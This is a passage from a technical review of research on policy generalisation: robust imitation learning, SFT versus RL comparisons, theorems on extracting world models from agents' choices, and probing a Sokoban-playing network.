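Gahlawat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with four state variables. The policy learned from 20 demonstrations without disturbances, so the tests with disturbances were outside its training conditions. Across 100 runs, the policy became unstable on its own, but with the adaptive controller it stayed within a bounded distance of the expert. The test does not distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, because the training data contained no range of disturbances.

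Staying near the expert may still be unsafe if the expert passes close to a hazard. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) therefore also changes the training. At each point on the expert's path, the method considers a set of probability distributions over nearby states and trains the policy against the worst of them. It also penalises predicted next states that come too close to a forbidden region. The worst case is taken over states rather than over physical parameters such as $b$.

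Their simulated drone learned from ten demonstrations to fly a circle with a 0.8-metre radius, beside a region it was not allowed to enter. Random forces pushed the plain policy off course. The adaptive controller kept the drone closer to the circle, but the drone still entered the forbidden region, as it had even without disturbances. With the new training, the drone followed most of the circle and cut inside it near the forbidden region's boundary.

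The size of the set of nearby states determines how much disturbance the policy prepares for. In principle, this size should be derived from the adaptive controller's error bound, but that bound depends on the learned policy, which in turn depends on the size. The drone flew safely in simulation, but its safety is not guaranteed because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the size by experiment.

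## Does training on reward generalise better than training on demonstrations?

Developers often train a pretrained model first on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on reward (reinforcement learning, or RL), so it matters how each stage affects the model's behaviour under new conditions. The best-known paper on this question, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), found that RL generalised much better than SFT, but later studies traced much of the difference to the demonstrations that the SFT models received.

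### Playing cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, it had to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model had to follow written directions through real streets. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

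Two further tests changed only the model's visual input. One replaced the black suits with red ones, and the other switched from New York to 18 routes in nine cities.

Every run started from a model that had already received some SFT. One copy then received more SFT on expert answers, and another received RL with the same amount of computation. In the card game, a checking program gave 5 points for a correct formula and −1 to −3 for various errors. It also reported wrong answers to the model, which had up to five tries at each hand.

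| Change at test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

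RL improved all six scores and SFT lowered all six, but the sizes of the changes are hard to compare. The rows for direction words count single steps, while the last row appears to count whole routes, since its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18. A route succeeds only if every step is right, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new direction words.

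The model may also have lost less ability than the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests. "Forward" and "stop" kept their names, but an attempt ended after two failed tries at a step, and the sample routes begin with a turn. A model that could not name the first turn would never reach the steps it could still do.

Some of RL's gain depended on letting the model try again. With the same amount of computation, RL raised the score under new card values by 6.0 points when the model had ten tries per hand, but by 0.5 points when it had one.

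### RL needed some SFT first

When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT in the text version of the card game, every RL run failed. The original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract a formula, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. A little SFT taught the model the answer format.

Too much SFT also caused trouble. One heavily trained model got less than 1% of steps right under the new direction words, and RL could not repair it. RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and this model kept following the old rule. The experiments therefore start with SFT and compare adding RL with adding more SFT. Chu and colleagues note that the need for SFT depends on the model, since the company DeepSeek had found that RL could work without it.

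### Own attempts, failures and small changes

A common RL method for language models, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards within the group. The weight of answer $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero.

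Unlike in SFT, the model in GRPO therefore learns from its own attempts, as in DAgger, and also from its failures. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four training objectives, which used either the model's own answers or fixed ones, with or without a penalty for wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers preserved earlier abilities better, even when the model learned only from its successes.

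Their explanation is that RL changes the model less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original policy $\pi_0$ and the new policy $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

For example, suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, and both grips earn the same reward. The table shows a hypothetical original policy and two improved versions of it.

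| Policy | Handle | Rim | Misses the cup | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Improves on its own attempts | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Copies someone who always uses the rim | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both improved policies succeed 99% of the time. The first still favours the handle because most of its successful attempts used it. The second no longer uses a grip that worked, which may also affect its behaviour in other tasks.

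Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. One curve fit the relationship between the divergence and how much the network forgot about clothing, for both SFT and RL ($R^2 = 0.96$). The relationship was looser in language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

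The digit task was simple enough that one could calculate which perfectly accurate labels required the smallest change to the network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as RL. In this experiment, RL's advantage came from the answers it taught the network, and SFT could achieve the same result with suitable labels.

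Forgetting old tasks may be related to failing when a rule changes, because a pretrained model can lose its ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by penalising changes to the model's weights during SFT on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Without the penalty, a Llama model solved none of the puzzles when the four moves had new names. With the strongest penalty, it solved 48% to 67%, but its success fell from 92% to 77% on the original puzzles and from 38% to 30% on a larger grid. The penalty preserved some ability to follow new instructions but also limited what the model learned about the puzzle.

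### Reward training for robot arms

RL also works for vision-language-action models, using a simulator to check whether each attempt succeeded. Shenfeld and colleagues used either RL or SFT to train OpenVLA to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Both methods improved the new skill, but SFT weakened the old ones, while RL caused almost no loss.

That experiment is about retaining familiar skills. Training on reward does not guarantee success with unfamiliar objects, and practice with too few objects can even make success less likely.

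Reward training has a clearer potential advantage for unfamiliar starting poses, one of the changes that most hurt the demonstration-trained policies on LIBERO-Plus. A designer can start each practice attempt from a different pose without recording a new demonstration. But the arm must succeed from some of these poses, by chance or from prior skill, because if every attempt fails, the algorithm has no successful movement to reinforce.

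### SFT as reward training with an unusual weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the problem in the training objective. RL changes a model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model, and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's weights. SFT increases the probability of the expert's answer $y^*$, and its update can take the same form:

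$$\nabla\ln\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the model reproduces the expert's answer exactly and 0 otherwise. In this view, SFT gives no reward for a correct answer that differs from the expert's. It also divides the reward by the answer's probability, so an expert answer with a probability of 1% has a weight of 100, while one at 50% has a weight of 2. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes updates too large and causes the model to overfit to unlikely answers.

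Their correction multiplies the loss for each token (a word or part of a word) by the probability $p_t$ that the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\ln p_t$$

The notation $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the factor as a constant. Wu and colleagues call the method dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). It requires changing one line of code.

The argument about excessive weights is weaker than it looks, because an answer with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100 but is sampled only 1% of the time, so the two cancel exactly. In ordinary SFT, the gradient on the correct token's score has magnitude $1-p_t$, which never exceeds 1. DFT reduces this to $p_t(1-p_t)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, the magnitude falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, and for one at 50% it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. DFT therefore works mainly by almost ignoring tokens the model gives a very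 low probability.

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) can help if the model already has most of the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 31.6% with DFT. On factual questions, where a model has to learn answers it does not expect, SFT raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

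Wu and colleagues also trained the mathematics model on about 140,000 of its own correct answers. Ordinary SFT scored 24.0%, GRPO (an RL method) 32.0% and DFT (a supervised method) 35.4%. This shows that a supervised method can beat RL. However, a checker had selected the answers, so the training still used a form of reward. The benchmarks contain new problems under familiar rules, so these results do not directly explain why SFT did badly when Chu and colleagues changed the rules.

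### The effect of a fixed prompt

When the same rule appears in every training prompt, a network can ignore it and still match every demonstration. Lin and colleagues suspected that this shortcut explained much of SFT's failure. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on Sokoban and the card game, then changed the names of the moves or the values of the face cards.

Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment to find out whether the models had lost the ability to play or were ignoring the instructions. They prompted the models to use the new move names but accepted only the old ones when scoring. Llama solved 92% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none of those with renamed moves, and 90% in the fake environment, so it could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names. Its results in the card game were similar, at 71%, 0% and 68%. Qwen, however, solved about a quarter of the card hands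 under new card values and only 1% in the fake environment, so it was not simply applying the old rule.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. They varied the prompts, using random words for the moves and several values for the face cards. They also added written reasoning to the demonstrations, which otherwise gave only the answer. The table shows Qwen's results.

| Training | Sokoban: renamed moves | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Cards: five cards |
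|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 88% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 58% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 67% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

The first column averages three sets of names. Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed moves, and also raised success from about 24% to 71% when all face cards counted as 5 or 7. However, they made almost no difference when the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the change that Chu and colleagues had tested. Those hands require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands did not contain. Success on them rose only when the demonstrations included reasoning. The fixed prompt therefore explains the failure with new direction words well, but only partly explains the failure in the card game.

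The comparison with RL is less secure. Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, which suggests that the training had not worked well. Lin and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its test scores, which makes every method look better than it would in use. The written reasoning came from a model already trained on these tasks with RL. That model generated 16 answers to each question, and Lin and colleagues kept the correct ones.

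### Matching the amount of data

SFT and RL often receive very different amounts of data from the same questions. RL may use eight attempts at each question, while SFT uses one correct answer. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. The SFT answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, or both.

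| Training | Examples | Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| SFT | about 15,000 | larger model | 34.9 |
| SFT | about 15,000 | RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT | about 15,000 | 70% RL-trained, 30% larger | 40.1 |
| SFT | about 138,000 | larger model | 36.7 |
| SFT | about 138,000 | RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT | about 138,000 | 90% RL-trained, 10% larger | 44.4 |
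| RL | about 138,000 attempts | its own attempts | 43.8 |

SFT came close to RL when trained on about 39,000 examples, as many as the correct attempts in RL. It caught up when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of these contain correct intermediate steps. The best mixture scored 0.6 points more than RL. But each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include the variation between training runs, so the result supports a tie more than a win for SFT.

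A larger dataset also takes more computation to train on, so Hou and colleagues tried making several passes over fewer answers while keeping total computation roughly constant. Scores fell, which suggests that the number of different answers matters. One reason may be that larger sets contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. When they removed answers that used the rarest methods from the training data, the model used those methods in 40 of its correct answers on one benchmark, compared with 108 for a model trained with them included.

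### Scores below chance

Some of the low SFT scores probably do not measure reasoning. The benchmark MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on 15,000 answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. The RL-trained model scored 45.7% and 31.8% on the same two tests.

Even a model that had learned nothing useful should score above 1% if the scoring program could extract its answers, so the likely cause of the low score is the answer format. The mathematics prompts required the final answer in a box, and a program that looks for an option letter in another form would mark such an answer wrong. It would also mark wrong any answer that reached the length limit before giving a final choice.

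Hou and colleagues report the individual benchmark scores for the 15,000-example models, so it is possible to recalculate the averages without these two tests.

| Training | All 12 benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, larger model's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

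RL's lead over SFT on the larger model's answers shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and over the mixture from 3.7 points to 0.2. With suitable answers, 15,000 examples may have been nearly enough, and part of the benefit of using 138,000 may have come from a more readable format. This is only a rough check, because it also discards any real difference in knowledge or reasoning on those two tests, and format may affect other benchmarks too.

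Answering in the wrong format is still a failure to adapt to a new prompt, much like using old move names in Sokoban. But varied prompts might be an easy fix, and wrong formatting is poor evidence that SFT prevents a model from reasoning in new areas.

### What does the reward contribute?

More data alone did not make SFT match RL. SFT on 138,000 examples gave an average score of 36.7 when the answers came from the larger model and 43.7 when they came from the RL-trained model. Replacing a tenth of the larger model's answers with the RL-trained model's raised the average to 41.3. Some of these differences may again be due to format. The source of the answers mattered less for a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 39.7 with the larger model's answers, 42.1 with the RL-trained model's, and 42.5 with RL itself.

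Most of the data that allowed SFT to match RL in these experiments came from reward-trained models. This was true of the 138,000 answers, the reasoning in Lin and colleagues' demonstrations, and the data in one of the digit experiments. RL had already produced answers that were correct and suited the model, and SFT could then copy them. A developer who uses such data avoids running RL on the final model, but someone must have run it earlier.

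SFT most clearly succeeded without help from a reward-trained model when the moves in Sokoban were renamed. A search program supplied the solutions, and varying the prompts was enough for SFT to reach 88% success, compared with 67% for RL. For changes of this kind, the variety of the demonstrations explains most of the difference. For harder puzzles and unfamiliar arithmetic, the demonstrations that worked contained reasoning from an RL-trained model, so the experiments do not show whether reasoning from another source would have worked as well.

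The remaining argument for RL is that it produces useful training data automatically. It collects many different attempts, keeps them close to what the model already does, and gives no weight to questions that the model always or never solves. Hou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who attribute part of RL's advantage to this focus on questions of medium difficulty. None of these experiments shows a large advantage for the reward objective itself once SFT has data of similar quantity, source and variety, though most tested language models on questions whose answers a program can check.

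However, RL does not itself vary the training conditions, which is why the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin. Whether a model learns from reward or demonstrations, someone has to vary the rules, scenes or goals it will need to tell apart.

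## Can what a policy knows be recovered from its behaviour or its network?

However a policy learns, the result is a network whose weights nobody can read. The policy's behaviour may still reveal what it knows. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* gives the example of a mouse that always chews open yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. An observer who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes. Some researchers have formalised this kind of inference in theorems about what a competent policy must encode. Others examine the network's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it runs.

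### Causal knowledge from changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, so it predicts what happens when someone interferes with one of them. For example, a falling barometer accompanies rain in ordinary weather data, but the data alone do not show that pushing the needle down by hand leaves the weather unchanged. An agent must know this to keep making good decisions about umbrellas after someone has tampered with the barometer.

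The proof recovers the model by finding mixtures of shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50%, and an examiner wants to know the ordinary chance of rain, $x$. The examiner considers a world in which someone makes it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the agent starts to carry an umbrella at a certain $q$, then

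$$q + (1-q)\,x = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.5-q}{1-q}$$

If the decision changes at $q \approx 0.286$, then $x = 0.3$. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* describes the intuition as working backwards from the variables that directly affect the agent's success to their causes, then to the causes of those.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.
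- The shifts include every mixture of local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to the others.
- The examiner has the agent's policy for each shift and knows how the agent's success is scored.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so there is something to adapt to.

Even then, the theorem has exceptions in finely tuned environments, where a variable affects the outcome but never its average. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and the examiner may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also give the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts.

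The first assumption excludes robots and game players. Their actions change the state, and the state determines their reward.

### Goals that offer a choice

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the state of their environment. They vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no change is irreversible. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic. The aim is to recover a world model, meaning a table of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

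A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the shelf, gripping the cup and lifting it, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of at most that depth,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

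The failure rate is relative to the best possible policy. With $\delta = 0.2$, an agent has to achieve at least 40% on a goal where the best policy achieves 50%. The theorem states that such a policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a wet cup is hard to lift, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$. To recover this number, an examiner offers the arm a choice of two tasks:

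- press the left button, then make $N$ attempts of which at most $k$ succeed;
- press the right button, then make $N$ attempts of which more than $k$ succeed.

The examiner needs only the first press, because it shows which task the arm has chosen. The right-hand task is easier when $k$ is small, and the left-hand task is easier when $k$ is large. The examiner raises $k$ step by step and notes the first value, $k^*$, at which the arm presses left. For an optimal agent, $k^*$ is the median number of successes.

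According to the paper's appendix, $N$ attempts require a goal of depth $2N+1$: one sub-goal for the button and two for each attempt (getting into position to act, and the outcome). A depth of 100 therefore allows 49 attempts. The median number of successes is 15, so the estimate is 15/49, or 0.306. The appendix's pseudocode subtracts half a success first, which gives 0.296. Both estimates are much closer to 0.3 than the theorem guarantees, since its error bound at $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0$ is about 0.065. At $n = 1{,}000$, which allows 499 attempts, the arm switches at 150 successes, the estimate is 0.301, and the bound is about 0.02.

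An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Let $X$ be the number of successes. If the agent presses left at $k$, its failure rate implies that $P(X \le k) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(X > k)$, and pressing right implies the reverse inequality. The switching point therefore satisfies

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

Neither tail can be very small, so $k^*$ cannot lie far from the expected number of successes, $Np$. Chebyshev's inequality gives $|k^*-Np| \le \sqrt{Np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$. Dividing by $N$ and setting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem. The table shows the results for the wet cup at depth 100.

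| Failure rate $\delta$ | Possible switching points | Possible estimates of 0.3 | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 14 or 15 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 13 to 16 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.092 |

An agent still gives a usable estimate if it succeeds only half as often as it could. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action has a 0.1% chance of knocking the cup over, the error bound at depth 100 is 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat such an accident as impossible.

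The method also needs many questions. A world with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over $k$ is faster than trying every value, but even six questions per probability would make 60 million questions, and a robot with a camera has far more than 1,000 states.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They used a simpler version of the method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows some of the results as the average error in the recovered probabilities.

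| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 4,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The extraction nevertheless became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Beyond a depth of 50, asking about deeper goals made little difference, presumably because the method can recover only the agent's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

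The errors are less impressive than they look. If the average covers all 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, as the paper's description indicates, estimating zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. By this measure, agents with 4,000 training steps did only slightly better than the all-zero estimate, and agents with 500 did much worse.

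The agents were also model-based, meaning each built a world model from its training data and planned with it. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the method. But it provides no evidence for the more surprising part of the theorem, that agents trained without a world model acquire one.

### Agents with narrower aims

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no better bound is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even an optimal policy of this kind puts no limit on any individual transition probability. For example, if a robot arm has to lift a cup on its next move, a firm grip is the right choice as long as it works at least as well as a loose one, whether it works 30% or 90% of the time.

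An agent that plans ahead but serves a single reward reveals a little more. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* reports a proof that, for any reward that differs between states, each of these policies is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns which policy is optimal therefore gains

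$$\log_2 |A|^{|S|} = |S|\,\log_2|A| \ \text{bits}$$

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 100 probability distributions, one for each state-action pair, so the policy provides less than half a bit about each on average. According to the explainer itself, the result is a long way from showing that the agent has anything worth calling a world model.

Most of the policies in the earlier sections are closer to this case than to an agent that accepts arbitrary goals. An Atari agent pursues points in one game, and a high score does not imply that it could answer the examiner's questions. Similarly, a model can propose legal taxi turns nearly all the time without having a coherent map.

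### New environments and new goals

The two theorems describe different kinds of flexibility, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Consider a kettle whose lamp and heating element both come on in the step after a robot presses the switch. To achieve whatever goal it is given in this kitchen, the robot needs to know how likely each combination of lamp and heat is after each action. It does not need to know whether the current reaches the lamp or the element first, because both circuits produce the same combinations.

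When the lamp burns out, the kettle stops working in one circuit but still boils in the other, and the robot cannot predict which will happen from a table of transition probabilities from the old kitchen. A policy can therefore be excellent at following new instructions and still fail after a small change to the equipment. The comparison is a little loose, because the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, while the 2025 theorem is about acting on it.

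### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. If the policy chooses at random, the examiner looks for the value of $k$ at which the left button becomes more likely than the right one. This requires access to the policy's probabilities or many repetitions of each question. The failure rate also has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button would achieve at least half the best success rate and reveal nothing. For the wet cup with 49 attempts and $\delta = 0$, the error bound rises from 0.065 to about 0.11.

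Oddly, the extension to hidden states means that a high success rate implies that the agent knows the transition probabilities, even if it receives the same observation in every state. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent needs knowledge only to choose which button to press. After that it can act at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action by chance.

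The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and Cifuentes suggests it may also fail if slow success counts for less. Both conditions matter for a real robot, which has to work from its camera and finish the job in a reasonable time.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original method, the two tasks with 49 attempts between them have $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, acceptable sequences of success and failure. In the new version, they have two. For example, the examiner may offer a choice between three successful lifts in a row and ten failures in a row. If each lift succeeds with probability $p = 0.3$, the successes have a probability of 2.7% and the failures 2.8%, so an optimal agent chooses the failures. If the examiner asks for eleven failures instead, the agent chooses the successes. With these simpler goals, the error for deterministic policies shrinks roughly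 in proportion to $\log n / n$.

But the simpler goals soon become almost impossible to achieve. A run of 100 failures has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. The theorem requires the agent to choose well between such goals, but no one could test by experiment whether it does.

### Uneven competence

A single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect deterministic policy whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal can maintain a single rate as goals get longer. For example, suppose that at one step the policy's action works 99% as often as the best action. If a goal requires this step 69 times in a row, the policy's success rate falls below half of the best possible, and it approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows.

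This objection does not affect the earlier theorem, which applies at a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. But Richens and colleagues also conclude that, for any fixed $\delta$ below 1, an examiner can make the recovered model as accurate as desired by increasing $n$. For most real agents, however, $\delta$ would rise with $n$.

Lu and colleagues also show how behaviour can support a false model. If a policy does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct an imaginary environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An arm that keeps reaching to the left looks skilled to an observer who assumes the cup is on the left. The examiner must therefore measure the agent's success in the real environment before drawing conclusions from its choices.

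Their alternative certifies transitions one at a time. The examiner offers a choice between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. An optimal agent switches to the smaller number once $p \le (r+1)/(n+1)$, so with $p = 0.3$ and 100 attempts it switches at $r = 30$, and the estimate is $30.5/101 = 0.302$. For a certified transition, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

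With $\delta = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the new bound is about 0.007 for the wet cup, compared with 0.065 for the older one. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its $n$ appears to count attempts, and each attempt uses two sub-goals under the older definition. At $\delta = 0.2$, the new bound is 0.078 and the old one is 0.073. The new bound's second term also does not shrink with more attempts, so the method suits agents that are nearly perfect on the transition being tested.

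To certify a transition, the examiner has to supply its true probability or a reliable estimate. The procedure accepts the transition only if that value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. In tests, certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones, but the procedure had already rejected transitions where the agent's choices disagreed with the supplied probability.

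The certificates still predicted where the agent would do well. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. An engineer with a simulator could use the method to find where a policy is reliable, but the method cannot reveal physics that the engineer doesn't already know.

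### Information without use

None of these theorems shows that a policy uses a world model when it acts. The examiner could extract transition probabilities in the same way from a huge lookup table that lists the right first move for every goal, even though the table only returns stored answers without predicting anything. Those answers preserve the knowledge of the environment that was needed to fill in the table, but the calculation that recovers probabilities from them takes place outside the policy.

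Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is a safer verb than "need", which could suggest that the agent relies on the model while acting. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term to learned simulators and video generators as well as next-state predictors, and that some would count any policy as an implicit world model.

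An agent can also know more than its behaviour shows. For example, it may predict the effects of its actions correctly but plan badly, so its choices give a poor estimate of what it has learned. Finding such knowledge requires access to the network.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many situations, records its activations $h$, and labels each situation with the fact of interest, such as whether the gripper holds a cup. A linear probe then learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each possible answer $c$, and gives the answer with the highest score:

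$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

If the probe is accurate on new situations, the activations contain the information. But the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with probes that receive only the raw input.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher shifts the activations in the direction the probe associates with a different answer, $h' = h + \alpha\,w_c$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift, and then runs the rest of the network. If the arm now opens its gripper as if it held a cup, the shifted activations influence its actions. The importance maps for Pong gave weaker evidence, because they marked the ball and paddles without showing how the network used them.

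Richens and colleagues warn that it is circular to expect an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its internal record of the world, because this amounts to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The warning applies to arguments that take the response for granted, but has less force when an experimenter alters the record and measures what happens.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions to study a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned from reward alone, without a built-in world model or search procedure. It has three layers with memory, which run three times before each move. The activations form a grid that matches the board, so the researchers could probe each square separately.

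For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Probes on the network's activations did this much better than probes on the picture of the board, so the network had computed something about its later moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the planned routes.

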